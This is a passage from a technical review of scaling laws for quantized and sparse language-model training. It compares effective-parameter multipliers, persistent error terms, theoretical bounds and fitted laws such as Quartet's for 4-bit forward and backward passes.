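To compare the two kinds of compression at equal training compute, the team also rounded the inputs of the linear layers, though not the attention computation. The table combines the resulting multipliers with several assumptions about speed. The linear column assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed and that the processor skips every zero. The quadratic column assumes that halving the bits quadruples the speed of arithmetic, because multiplying two P-bit integers takes on the order of P² one-bit operations. Both columns assume that the whole training step speeds up. The last column applies the linear speedup to the forward pass alone, the only pass these experiments compressed.

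| Compression | ρ_N | s·ρ_N, linear | s·ρ_N, quadratic | s·ρ_N, forward pass only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 0.857 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 0.747 | 3.0 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 0.289 | 2.3 | 18 | 0.41 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 0.067 | 1.1 | 17 | 0.10 |
| 50% of weights zero | 0.871 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 75% of weights zero | 0.622 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

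If speedups are linear, zeroing half the weights is about as good as training in 8 bits, and both halve the computation. At a quarter of the computation, 4-bit training does better than 75 percent sparsity. 4-bit training has the highest product in the column, 3.0, which would lower the loss above E by about 18 percent under the corrected Chinchilla constants. The best precision is therefore 4 bits, compared with 7 to 8 bits in Kumar and colleagues' law.

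The best precision depends on how much faster each format runs. Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces ρ_N so little that 4-bit arithmetic needs to be only 15 percent faster to be worthwhile. Going from 4 bits to 2 reduces ρ_N by a factor of 2.6, so 2-bit arithmetic would have to run more than 2.6 times as fast as 4-bit. It runs twice as fast under linear counting and four times as fast under quadratic counting, which is why the optimum moves to 2 bits in the quadratic column. One bit is nearly as good, but the law fits the 1-bit runs least well. Going below 4 bits is mostly theoretical for now, because hardware supports low-precision multiplication only down to 4 bits.

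In the forward-only column, where the backward pass stays in 16 bits, 4-bit training only breaks even. The product of 3.0 requires the backward pass to run in 4 bits too without further loss of quality, which this sweep did not test. Sparsity loses less of its advantage, because zeroed weights also reduce the work of computing activation gradients in the backward pass. Weight gradients still need the full computation, since the straight-through estimator updates the zeroed weights too. With two of the three multiplications sped up, the product is 1.31 at 50 percent sparsity and 1.24 at 75 percent.

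The sparsity multipliers also come from runs in which the zeros could fall anywhere in a row, which current processors cannot exploit. In the 100-million-parameter test described in the first section, the 2:4 pattern gave a loss of 3.274, while 2-bit weights gave 3.250 or 3.268, depending on the grid. If 2-bit weights have a ρ_N of 0.702, the 2:4 pattern must have a lower one, which puts its product below 1.4 even with ideal hardware.

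### A second set of multipliers

Panferov and colleagues also found that 4 bits works best when both weights and activations are rounded. Before rounding, their method multiplies the numbers by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed matrix of plus and minus ones that spreads outliers over many values. The resulting values roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the method uses the scale that minimizes the squared rounding error for that distribution. The backward pass runs in 16 bits and drops gradients for values that rounding has moved too far.

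The team trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter. The fitted ρ_N is 1.02 at 8 bits, 0.70 at 4, 0.43 at 3, 0.16 at 2 and 0.02 at 1. If speed is inversely proportional to bit width, multiplying ρ_N by the speedup over 16 bits gives 2.0, 2.8, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, so 4 bits is best. The team derived this optimum for the compute used to run a heavily trained model, where only the forward pass needs to be faster. Without the Hadamard step, losses were higher, but 4 bits was still better than 16.

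The two sets of multipliers are close at 4 bits, but at 2 bits the simpler method's value is nearly twice as high. This is surprising, since the more elaborate method should do less damage. Part of the explanation may be that a multiplier converts an increase in loss into lost parameters, and the conversion depends on the fitted exponent α. If compression makes the size term 20 percent larger, ρ_N is 0.59 when α is 0.35 but 0.48 when α is 0.25. The longer training in the second study would also lower ρ_N if the damage grows with data.

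A persistent error of the kind Kim and colleagues propose would matter more with a smaller product. To cancel the gain at Gopher's compute budget, the error would have to be about 0.03 with a product of 3.0, but 0.001 would be enough with a product of 1.03.

### Predicting the multiplier from rounding error

Measuring each of these multipliers took a series of training runs. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* replaces those runs with a short calculation. Draw random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, compress them in the chosen format, and average the squared differences from the originals. This mean squared error (MSE) is 0 for a perfect format and 1 for a format that turns every number into zero. The multiplier is then

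ρ_N = tanh(F·log_{1/4}(MSE))^C,

where F and C are constants fitted to training runs. The logarithm converts the error into an equivalent number of bits, because the best possible code with b bits per number has an error of 4^(−b) on Gaussian data. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so ρ_N approaches 1 for very precise formats. A convergence theorem in the same paper offers some theoretical support for linking loss to rounding error.

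The formula fits almost as well as giving each format its own freely fitted ρ_N, with a fitting error of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. A logistic curve had a fitting error of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, but this rose to 1.1 × 10⁻³ when the curve was constrained, as tanh is, to give 1 for a perfect format and 0 for a format with an error of 1. The team also reports that the formula fits quantized runs considerably better than Kumar and colleagues' law does. Replacing the Gaussian with distributions that have more extreme values made the predictions worse.

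Frantar and colleagues measured multipliers that provide a separate test. The table below gives errors calculated for a Gaussian distribution, with the best evenly spaced grid for each number of bits and, for sparsity, with the numbers closest to zero removed.

| Compression of the weights | Error on Gaussian numbers | Measured ρ_N |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.012 | 0.923 |
| 50% zeros, free placement | 0.071 | 0.871 |
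| 2-bit | 0.119 | 0.702 |
| 50% zeros, 2:4 pattern | 0.132 | Below 0.702 |
| 75% zeros, free placement | 0.276 | 0.622 |
| 1-bit | 0.363 | 0.466 |

The error ranks all six correctly, including the 2:4 pattern, which has nearly twice the error of free placement. A tanh curve can fit the five measured multipliers to within about 0.06, but both sparsity values lie above the curve and all three quantized values lie below it. Zeroing weights seems to do slightly less harm than its Gaussian error suggests.

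The calculation is already useful for comparing similar formats. It indicates that the 4-bit floating-point format E2M1 should be no better than 4-bit integers, and Panferov and colleagues found it slightly worse in training runs. It also gives a way to judge schemes that keep a few outliers in high precision. In the unified study's tests, using the extra bits to represent all the numbers more finely worked better than these schemes.

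### Multiplying multipliers

Frantar and colleagues had left open what happens when a model is both sparse and quantized. In the later study, the combined multiplier was close to the product of the separate ones:

ρ_N(sparse and quantized) ≈ ρ_N(sparse)·ρ_N(quantized).

Kumar and colleagues had already found this for weights and activations rounded separately. The new runs extend it to zeroing and rounding the same weights, to sparse weights with sparse activations, and to sparse quantized weights with quantized activations. The runs covered sparsities of 25, 50 and 75 percent and precisions of 2, 4 and 6 bits. The product was within about 0.01 of the directly fitted multiplier, except at 2 bits.

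The earlier sweep fits this pattern too. Frantar and colleagues observed that halving the activation bits from 4 to 2 harmed the model about as much as halving its size. Halving the ρ_N of 0.747 for 4-bit weights and activations gives about 0.37 for 4-bit weights with 2-bit activations. Rounding the weights to 2 bits as well multiplies ρ_N by 0.77, lowering it to 0.289. With 16-bit activations, the same change in the weights multiplied ρ_N by 0.76.

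For a model with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, the rule gives ρ_N = 0.923 × 0.871 = 0.80 if the zeros can be placed freely, and less than 0.923 × 0.702 = 0.65 if they follow the 2:4 pattern. If the activations also have 4 bits, ρ_N falls to 0.65 with free placement and to less than 0.52 with 2:4. The ideal speedup is then 4 × 2 = 8, so s·ρ_N is 5.2 with free placement and less than 4.2 with 2:4, compared with 3.0 for 4-bit weights and activations without sparsity.

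Going from 4 bits to 2 would also halve the compute, but it lowers the product to 2.3. By these figures, a developer who already trains in 4 bits would gain more from sparsity than from reducing precision further, as long as the 2:4 pattern keeps more than half of the effective parameters.

In a direct test, Panferov and colleagues found that models trained with 4-bit weights and activations and a version of the 2:4 pattern were slightly less efficient than dense 4-bit models. If they counted the sparse format as twice as fast, the pattern multiplied ρ_N by just under 0.5, which cancels the speedup. Other estimates of this multiplier for 2:4 are 0.78 from the 2023 sweeps, below 0.70 from the 2025 sweep and about 0.54 from Meta's billion-parameter model.

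Differences in training method may explain part of this spread. Frantar and colleagues let every zeroed weight receive a gradient, while QuEST blocks the gradient for most of them. The unified study compared two ways of updating weights in a 30-million-parameter model. The standard method updated only the weights that the forward pass had kept. The alternative also updated the smallest weights, blocking only a band of values just below the cut-off, and gave a higher ρ_N across sparsities from 10 to 90 percent.

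Both methods zero the same share of the smallest weights, so they have the same Gaussian error. The error can therefore predict ρ_N only for a given training method.

The error formula and the product rule also cannot both be exact. Once half the weights are zero, rounding the rest to 4 bits raises the Gaussian error only from 0.071 to about 0.078. Judging by the table, that increase should reduce ρ_N by 1 to 3 percent, but under the product rule the reduction is 8 percent.

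### Small models and one larger test

The unified study used about 250 runs with models of 30 to 200 million parameters, all trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Because data grew in proportion to model size, the runs cannot separate damage that grows with data from damage that shrinks only slowly as models grow. The product rule also became inaccurate under extreme compression, in 2-bit settings where ρ_N fell to around 0.1 or lower. The team attributes this to the optimizer working less well. Formats with so few values may need their own constants.

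A larger experiment gives the product rule some support. *Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity* (2024) compares two of Google's Gemma 3 models in a pre-training run of 26 billion tokens. The larger model had 3.2 billion parameters, 1-bit weights, 4-bit activations and the 2:4 pattern. It scored 45.2 percent, against 44.9 percent for the smaller, 16-bit model, which had 700 million parameters. If the two are equivalent, ρ_N is about 0.22.

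The 2025 multipliers predict a similar value. They are 0.466 for 1-bit weights and about 0.81 for 4-bit activations, and multiplying them by 0.5 to 0.7 for the 2:4 pattern gives 0.19 to 0.26. The comparison covers only one pair of models and uses accuracy instead of loss. The combination saves more memory than training compute. Chips without 1-bit arithmetic would run it at most 8 times as fast as a 16-bit dense model, which gives an s·ρ_N of about 1.8, well below the 3.0 for 4 bits alone.

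## What theory predicts

Several of the laws described so far fit small sweeps almost equally well, so the fits alone can't show which form the damage takes. Theoretical work instead derives the terms a scaling law should contain from how rounding works. The results so far cover simplified cases, such as losses with a single valley or models with only one trained layer. Even so, depending on the assumptions, they produce every form in the first section's table, including a persistent error and a changed exponent.

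### Capacity and optimization

Kim and colleagues divide a rounded model's loss above E into two parts. The capacity gap is the difference between E and the lowest loss that any rounded setting of the N weights could reach. The optimization gap is how far the model's loss is above that lowest loss, averaged over the T training steps. Rounding in the backward pass affects only the optimization gap, because it changes how training moves between weight settings but leaves the available settings the same.

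The team represents the capacity gap by the multiplier ρ_N, as earlier laws do, without deriving it. The theory concerns the optimization gap. It covers plain gradient descent with the straight-through estimator, where θ̂ stands for the rounded weights and θ for the stored ones. It also assumes a convex loss, one that curves upward everywhere and so has no false minima. With a learning rate of c/√T, the optimization gap is at most

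(R/c + c·avg‖ĝ‖²)/(2√T) + G·√(avg‖θ̂ − θ‖²) + avg(‖b‖·‖θ − q\*‖).

q\* is the best rounded setting, R is the squared distance from the starting weights to q\*, ĝ is the gradient estimated at θ̂, b is the bias (systematic error) of ĝ, and G is an upper bound on the typical size of the true gradient. Each average is over the T steps.

The proof uses convexity to bound the excess loss at each step by the gradient times the distance from θ̂ to q\*. This distance consists of the rounding error θ̂ − θ, which produces the term with G, and the distance from θ to q\*. Each update changes the squared distance from θ to q\* by a known amount. Adding up these changes cancels everything except the starting distance and the squared step sizes, which together shrink as 1/√T. The bias term remains because a biased gradient keeps pushing the weights in a wrong direction.

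At a fixed batch size, T is proportional to the number of training tokens, so the term that shrinks as 1/√T corresponds to the data term of a scaling law and motivates the multiplier ρ_D. The rounding error need not shrink with longer training because the grid stays equally coarse, so it motivates including a persistent error term for the forward pass. The gradient bias motivates a second persistent term for the backward pass.

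### A weight that never settles

An upper bound limits the damage but can't prove that any occurs. Kim and colleagues therefore add a one-weight example. The loss is (θ̂ − 1/4)², where θ̂ is the stored weight rounded to the nearest integer, with 1/2 rounding up to 1. The table shows four steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Stored weight | Rounded weight | Loss | Change to the stored weight |
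|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 9/16 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 1/16 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 1/16 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 1/16 | +0.05 |

After the fourth step the stored weight is back at 0.50, so the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. The average loss is 3/16. The best integer, 0, has a loss of 1/16, so the optimization gap is 1/8 however long training lasts. A smaller learning rate makes the stored weight move less but leaves the cycle unchanged. The rounded weight averages 1/4, which is the target, but a model restricted to integers can't use that average.

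In this tiny model, a developer could stop training at a step where the rounded weight is 0. In a model with millions of such weights at different points in their cycles, about a quarter would round to the wrong value at any moment.

The example is also a worst case. If the target lies a fraction f of the way between two grid values, with f below one half, the excess is f·(1 − 2f), which is largest at f = 1/4. For a randomly placed target, the excess averages 1/12, the same as the average capacity gap. Both gaps are proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so each extra bit divides them by four. The rounding term in the general bound is proportional to the spacing, so each extra bit halves it. The persistent error that Dremov and colleagues fitted to their sweep falls by a factor of 2.7 per bit, which is between these two rates.

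Both the bound and the example hold model size N fixed, so they show that an error can remain after unlimited training but not how it changes with N. Kim and colleagues' law makes the error independent of N as well, which is a modelling choice. If the error shrank as models grew, it would behave more like a multiplier on N than like a floor.

Their fits also do not fully match the bound. Under the bound, a backward method designed to give unbiased gradients should have a bias term of zero and a lower ρ_D because of the added gradient noise. The fit instead gives a ρ_D of 1 and a small persistent error. One possible reason is that the bound requires a learning rate that falls as 1/√T, while the team used the same peak rate for every training length, so the noise may not have shrunk as the bound assumes.

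### Adam on compressed weights

Language models have non-convex losses, and developers usually train them with Adam. A theorem in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* covers this case for any compression method, including setting weights to zero. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change abruptly, and that the gradient estimates are unbiased, with limited size and variance. The expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step is then at most

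K₁·N·avg‖θ̂ − θ‖ + K₂·√N/√T + a term of order N^(3/2)/T,

where K₁ and K₂ collect constants that don't depend on N or T in any important way. The last two terms also appear in the theory of uncompressed Adam and vanish with longer training. The first is the number of parameters times the average compression error, and it stays.

This gives only loose support for predicting ρ_N from a format's error on Gaussian numbers. A small gradient means training has nearly stopped improving the model, which can happen at a high loss as well as a low one. The dependence on model size also conflicts with the fitted law, in which compression does less damage to larger models. If every weight has the same typical error, the length of the error vector grows as √N, so the first term grows as N^(3/2).

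The theorem also does not favour a multiplier over a persistent error. Kim and colleagues justify a persistent error with their own analysis, and they cite the theorem as a similar one. Similar theorems therefore support two competing laws, and researchers have to use data to choose between them.

For weight sparsity, the theorem's compression term disappears if the set of zeroed weights stays fixed, because the stored and compressed weights are then identical. The network trains like an ordinary smaller one, with a capacity gap but no persistent optimization error. This applies to the last quarter of a gradual pruning run, but not to methods that reselect the zeros at every step, where a weight near the cut-off could switch on and off much as the integer weight does above.

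There is little other theory about sparsity. In their argument for the average parameter count, Jin and colleagues assume the power law for dense models and do not explain it. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) notes that pruning a network typically produces a plateau, then a power-law rise in error, then a collapse, while the error from quantization grows steadily. It adds that no unified theory explains the difference.

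### Linear regression with rounding

A model simple enough to solve mathematically can yield a scaling law, which is more specific than a general bound. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study such a model in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. Each input has many components, and the i-th has variance i^(−a), with a above 1, so a few components carry most of the information and a long tail carries the rest. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ². The model receives N fixed random mixtures of the components and learns one weight for each. It trains in a single pass over D examples at a constant learning rate, and its final weights are the average of the weights over the run.

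In exact arithmetic and up to constant factors, the loss is

N^(−(a−1)) + D^(−(a−1)/a) + σ².

This is a Chinchilla law with α = a − 1 and β = (a − 1)/a. The model can capture roughly the N strongest directions, and the variances of the rest add up to about N^(−(a−1)). D examples are enough to learn the directions whose variance is above about 1/D.

Zhang and colleagues then round seven quantities: the data, the mixing matrix, the mixtures, the labels, the weights, the predictions and the prediction errors. They use stochastic rounding, which randomly picks one of the two neighbouring grid values, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The rounding error is called signal-dependent noise if its variance is proportional to the square of the number, as in floating-point formats, and signal-independent noise if its variance is the same for every number, as in integer formats.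 The table gives the effects in the upper bounds.

| | Signal-dependent noise | Signal-independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Effective model size | Unchanged (ρ_N = 1) | Reduced, more so for larger models |
| Effective data | Reduced | Reduced |
| Additive error | Present, the same at every N and D | Present, larger for larger models |

Rounding the weights, predictions and prediction errors makes each update noisier, so the model needs more examples to average out the noise, which lowers ρ_D. Rounding the data, mixing matrix and mixtures adds noise to the regression's inputs, which makes the fitted coefficients too small. These coefficients are wrong for the exact inputs used in testing, and this produces the additive error.

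For signal-dependent noise the formulas are

ρ_D = [(1 + ε₂)/(1 − ε₃)^(1/a)]^(−a/(a−1)) and additive error = ε₃,

where ε₂ combines the noise in the updates and ε₃ the noise in the inputs. Suppose a = 1.5 and each of the six roundings that enter these formulas has an error variance equal to 1 percent of the squared signal. Then ρ_D is 0.86 and the additive error 0.03. Because the bounds hold only up to unknown constant factors, these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict a loss.

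Signal-independent noise also reduces effective model size because it adds the same variance to every direction. The signal in the weakest direction the model uses has a variance of about N^(−a), and that direction is useless if the noise is stronger. With a = 1.5 and an input noise of 10⁻⁵ per direction, the formula gives a ρ_N of about 0.86 for 1,000 parameters but 0.01 for 10,000, so the larger model would have the smaller effective size.

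Zhang and colleagues think these results explain both the multiplier on N that Kumar and colleagues had fitted to integer formats and the additive penalty that Sun and colleagues had fitted to floating-point formats. Both laws match the results only partly. Kumar and colleagues' multiplier, ρ_N, is the same for every model size, and their law has no additive error. Sun and colleagues' penalty grows with data, while the additive error here does not.

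The team also proves lower bounds, which show that some damage is unavoidable. These bounds confirm the loss of effective data and the additive error, but not the reduction in effective model size. The team attributes this gap to the difficulty of the proof. The size of the additive error also remains uncertain, because its upper bound is proportional to ε₃ and its lower bound to ε₃². For an ε₃ of 0.03, the two differ by a factor of more than 30, ignoring the unknown constants.

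Simulations produced exponents close to the predictions, for example 0.50 and 0.34 where the theory gives 1/2 and 1/3. But the noise was tiny, with a variance of 10⁻³ relative to the signal in one case and 10⁻⁸ in absolute terms in the other. By the theorem's formula, signal-independent noise that small lowers the effective model size by less than 1 percent. The simulations therefore test the ordinary scaling law much more than the effects of rounding.

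### How real rounding differs from the model

The definition of signal-dependent noise doesn't describe floating-point rounding well. It requires the error in a vector to point along the vector itself, as if one random factor had multiplied all its entries. Such noise preserves the relative strengths of the directions, so ρ_N stays at 1. Actual rounding makes a separate error in each entry. Because the random mixtures all have similar variances, these errors spread fairly evenly over all directions, much like signal-independent noise.

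The same issue affects an earlier result. *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Su and Zou, 2025) finds that larger batches reduce the damage from rounding predictions and prediction errors when the noise is signal-independent, but not when it is signal-dependent. The paper defines signal-dependent noise with a single random factor for the whole batch, so the error can't average out. If each example were rounded separately, the error should at least partly average out.

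Wang and Mahoney (2026) avoid this problem in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* by modelling stochastic rounding of each entry to a floating-point grid. Their model is otherwise similar, with one trained layer on top of fixed random features. It has a second exponent, b, between 1 and a, for how quickly the target's dependence on the weaker directions falls off. They round only the copy of the features used for the prediction (forward) and the copy used in the gradient (backward). Their upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors, so the rates are exact within the model.

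With fixed learning rate, batch size and label noise, and with the weights averaged over training, backward rounding adds a penalty of about

4^(−p)·D^(1/a)/N,

where p is the number of mantissa bits. This is the form that grows with data and shrinks with model size, here derived from the mechanics of training. Along the path that is compute-optimal in exact arithmetic, D grows as N^a, so the penalty stays constant and looks like a persistent error. As under Sun and colleagues' fitted law, a developer can make it shrink by training a larger model on less data, but then loss falls more slowly with compute. The table shows how fast the loss above σ² falls along the best path for each choice.

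| Forward features | Backward features | Loss falls with compute as | With a = 2 and b = 1.5 | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | C^(−1/6) | N^a |
| Rounded | Exact | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | C^(−1/6) | N^a |
| Exact | Rounded | C^(−(b−1)/(a+b)) | C^(−1/7) | N^(a/b) |
| Rounded | Rounded | C^(−(b−1)/(2a)) | C^(−1/8) | N |

Rounding only the forward features leaves the slope of the frontier unchanged. Rounding the backward features makes it shallower, and rounding both makes it shallower still. None of these choices creates an error floor. Low precision can therefore look like either an error floor or a changed exponent, depending on whether the developer adjusts the ratio of data to model size.

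More bits restore the original slope almost completely. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the two passes together need about half a bit more for each tenfold increase in compute to keep rounding damage at a fixed share of the remaining loss. The laws of Kim and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues also predict that the best precision rises slowly with the compute budget.

The backward pass needs more bits than the forward pass when the finished model is the average of the weights over the run, but the reverse is true when it is the last set of weights. At a constant learning rate, gradient noise also gives the last set of weights an error floor, even in exact arithmetic. A floor measured in low-precision runs could therefore come partly from the learning-rate schedule, unless the comparison with 16-bit runs removes that part.

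Wang and Mahoney's simulations don't yet confirm the shallower slope. With one mantissa bit in both passes, loss fell faster with compute than the predicted C^(−1/8), but the runs trained for longer than the theorem covers. At one fixed compute budget, the rounded runs reached a loss 9.7 percent lower than runs with exact arithmetic, because rounded arithmetic uses less compute per operation and so allowed a larger model and longer training.

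### From linear models to transformers

These linear models don't reproduce the exponents of language models even without rounding. In both, the data exponent β equals α/a, so it is always smaller than the size exponent α. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the corrected Chinchilla value of α, 0.348, would imply a β of about 0.26, but the measured value is 0.366. There is little reason to trust the models' exponents for rounding damage more than those for ordinary training.

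The linear models also use features that are fixed in advance, whereas a transformer learns its own. It could learn features that tolerate rounding better, but it also passes rounded numbers through dozens of layers, where errors can build up. The linear models include neither effect, so they don't show which is larger.

In a small experiment, Wang and Mahoney trained a six-layer transformer on 200 million tokens with one-bit stochastic rounding of the activations. Using the same rounded activations for the prediction and the weight gradient gave a lower loss than rounding them separately for each. Their theory covers only separate rounding.

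Convex bounds allow for a persistent error, and the one-weight example proves that rounding to the nearest value can cause one, which is a good reason to include a term for it in a scaling law. But the bounds cannot predict the size of the error for a large transformer, because it depends on unknown quantities such as the typical gradient along the training path and how strongly the loss curves around each weight. Measuring it requires training runs that vary both model size and training length.

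## Tests of the laws when both passes are quantized

The backward pass accounts for about two thirds of training compute, so keeping it in 16 bits gives up most of the possible speedup. If only the forward pass is quantized and it runs four times as fast as in BF16, a training step runs only 1.33 times as fast. Two groups have fitted scaling laws with separate terms for the two passes. Castro and colleagues used only multipliers in their law, while Kim and colleagues also included persistent errors, which changes the predicted best precision for large budgets.

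Rounding the forward pass restricts what the model can compute, while rounding in the backward pass only adds error to the weight updates. Random gradient errors largely average out over thousands of steps, but biased errors can accumulate.

### Rounding gradients without bias

Stochastic rounding removes rounding bias. Suppose a scaled gradient is 2.4, between the grid values 2 and 3. Rounding to the nearest value gives 2 every time, while stochastic rounding gives 3 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, so the average is 2.4.

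Tseng, Yu and Park (2025) point out in *Training LLMs with MXFP4* that this is not quite enough in MXFP4. The power-of-two scale can leave the largest number in a block at almost 8, but the largest value the format can represent is 6, so the standard conversion clips about 3 percent of the entries. Their method multiplies every entry by 3/4 before rounding, then multiplies the product of the two matrices by 16/9.

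Stochastic rounding also adds noise, and an outlier increases that noise by forcing a coarse scale on its whole block. The usual remedy is a random Hadamard transform, which flips the signs of randomly chosen entries and then applies the Hadamard matrix described earlier. For example, it turns the block (8, 0, 0, 0) into four numbers of magnitude 4. If both inputs of a multiplication go through the same transform, the transforms cancel in the product.

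In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) measured the mean squared error of rounding Gaussian numbers to NVFP4. It was 0.0235 with stochastic rounding and 0.0090 with rounding to the nearest value. Their alternative, MS-EDEN, is unbiased, like stochastic rounding, but has an error of 0.0094. It rotates the numbers, rounds them to the nearest value, and multiplies each block's scale by a factor that corrects the average shrinkage. These factors lie between about 0.94 and 1.06, too close to 1 for an 8-bit scale to represent, so MS-EDEN rounds the scales stochastically instead of the numbers.

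### Quartet's law

Castro and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 30, 50, 100 and 200 million parameters on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter. They fitted

L = (A·(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B·(ρ_D·D)^(−β))^γ + E,

where ρ_N depends only on the forward format and ρ_D only on the backward one. They fitted the other constants to unquantized runs (A = 1.52 × 10^5, α = 0.589, B = 5.25 × 10^5, β = 0.544, γ = 0.274, E = 1.35), then held these fixed while fitting the two multipliers.

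The team first used the multipliers to compare ways of rounding to MXFP4, with one pass rounded at a time. QuEST, described earlier, is the Hadamard method with an error-minimizing scale.

| Rounding method | ρ_N in the forward pass | ρ_D in the backward pass, at 800 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| To the nearest value | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST | 0.65 | 0.18 |

QuEST has the smallest rounding error and is best in the forward pass, but its bias makes it by far the worst in the backward pass. The damage from bias also depends on the length of training, so a constant ρ_D describes a biased method poorly. For gradients, rounding to the nearest value did better than stochastic rounding in short runs but worse beyond about 400 tokens per parameter.

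The complete method, Quartet, uses QuEST in the forward pass and stochastic rounding with random rotations in the backward pass. Its fitted multipliers are ρ_N = 0.64 and ρ_D = 0.94, compared with 0.50 and 0.15 for the strongest earlier 4-bit method in the comparison. These values were fitted only to 30-million-parameter models, so they can't show whether the damage from forward rounding shrinks as models grow.

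The team used the law to map where 4-bit training beats 8-bit training, treating 8 bits as lossless and assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed. The map holds fixed both training compute and forward-pass compute, which determines how expensive the finished model is to run. A 4-bit forward pass then allows twice as many parameters as an 8-bit one but fewer training tokens, so it helps when the model is already training on plenty of data. With the published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than about 140 tokens per parameter to benefit if the backward pass has 4 bits, and more than about 310 if it has 8. The team notes that Llama-3-8B, at roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, is well inside the 4-bit region, but this applies multipliers from 30-million-parameter models to one more than 200 times as large.

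If the compute needed to run the finished model doesn't matter, the law instead predicts that an 8-bit forward pass with a 4-bit backward pass is best. Relative to 8 bits in both passes, the product s·ρ_N·ρ_D is 1.41 for this combination, 1.20 for 4 bits in both passes, and 0.77 for 4 bits only in the forward pass. The best choice is the same at every budget because the law contains only multipliers.

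### A law with persistent errors

Kim and colleagues, at Amazon, kept Quartet's law and added one persistent error for each pass:

L = (A·(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B·(ρ_D·D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E.

The previous section's bound on the optimization gap motivates the two new terms. To test them, the team trained Qwen3-style models with 280, 430, 640 and 910 million parameters on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. They combined three forward formats with five backward formats at every model size and token count, which gave 375 data points. They also refitted both laws to 84 of the published Quartet runs.

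In each test, the team left out the largest models or the longest runs, fitted both laws to the rest, and used the fits to predict the losses of the omitted quantized runs. The last two columns of the table are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Runs | Left out of the fit | Typical error, Quartet's law | Typical error with ε_f and ε_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MXFP4 | 200 million parameters | 0.0128 | 0.0038 |
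| Llama, MXFP4 | 800 tokens per parameter | 0.0095 | 0.0071 |
| Qwen3, MXFP8 and NVFP4 | 910 million parameters | 0.0029 | 0.0023 |
| Qwen3, MXFP8 and NVFP4 | 35.8 billion tokens | 0.0052 | 0.0025 |

The new law's mean squared error was 1.6 to 11 times lower across the four tests. The largest improvement came on the 200-million-parameter Llama models, where Quartet's law predicted losses that were too low. The gap to 16 bits therefore shrank more slowly with model size than a constant ρ_N allows. But none of the tests goes far beyond the fitted range. The Llama tests double the model size or the data, and the Qwen3 tests go from 640 to 910 million parameters and from 30.0 to 35.8 billion tokens. The longer Qwen3 runs also branch off from shorter ones just before the final drop in learning rate, so runs of the same model share most of their training and are not independent.

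The evidence is much stronger for the forward error term, ε_f, than for the backward term, ε_b. Removing ε_f triples the squared error (as a geometric mean over the four tests), while removing ε_b raises it by only 9 percent. Predictions improve without ε_b in two of the tests, including the one at 800 tokens per parameter, where the typical error falls from 0.0071 to 0.0043. The backward term helps substantially only at 35.8 billion tokens, where removing it raises the typical error from 0.0025 to 0.0049.

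The next table shows the fitted constants for the Qwen3 runs. It gives both values where the fit for larger models differs from the fit for more data.

| Pass and format | Multiplier | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, MXFP8 | ρ_N = 0.987 or 0.984 | 0.0021 or 0.0016 |
| Forward, NVFP4 | ρ_N = 0.922 or 0.923 | 0.0151 or 0.0152 |
| Backward, MXFP8 | ρ_D = 0.998 or 1.000 | 0.0004 or 0.0008 |
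| Backward, NVFP4 with MS-EDEN | ρ_D = 1.000 | 0.0076 |
| Backward, NVFP4 with rotation and stochastic rounding | ρ_D = 1.000 | 0.0076 |
| Backward, NVFP4 with stochastic rounding only | ρ_D = 1.000 | 0.0215 or 0.0211 |

The two fits agree closely, but they share 270 data points, so their agreement is weak evidence that the constants are right. For all three 4-bit backward methods, ρ_D equals its 16-bit value, and the whole penalty is in the persistent error. The data multiplier that Castro and colleagues introduced for the backward pass therefore has no effect in the NVFP4 fits. A penalty that grew slightly with data could produce the same result, since neither a multiplier nor a constant can represent that growth.

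In the Llama refit, ρ_N for MXFP4 rises from Castro and colleagues' 0.64 to between 0.77 and 0.80, because a persistent forward error of 0.034 to 0.040 now accounts for part of the quality loss. The multiplier for the same rounding can therefore be much higher or lower depending on the formula's other terms.

### Which parts of a recipe matter

Before fitting the law, Kim and colleagues tested combinations of components from two existing NVFP4 recipes. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe uses one scale for each 16-by-16 square of weights, so that the rounded weights stay the same when the backward pass transposes the matrix. Quartet II gives each block of 16 weights its own scale and re-rounds the weights for the backward pass. It also tries two scales for each block, mapping the largest number to 6 or to 4, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. The table shows how much each combination raised the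 loss over BF16 for a 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens.

| Forward pass | Backward: BF16 | MS-EDEN | Rotation and stochastic rounding | Stochastic rounding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0 | 0.36% | 0.32% | 0.72% |
| NVFP4, one scale per 16 weights, best of two scales | 0.94% | 1.07% | 1.14% | 1.42% |
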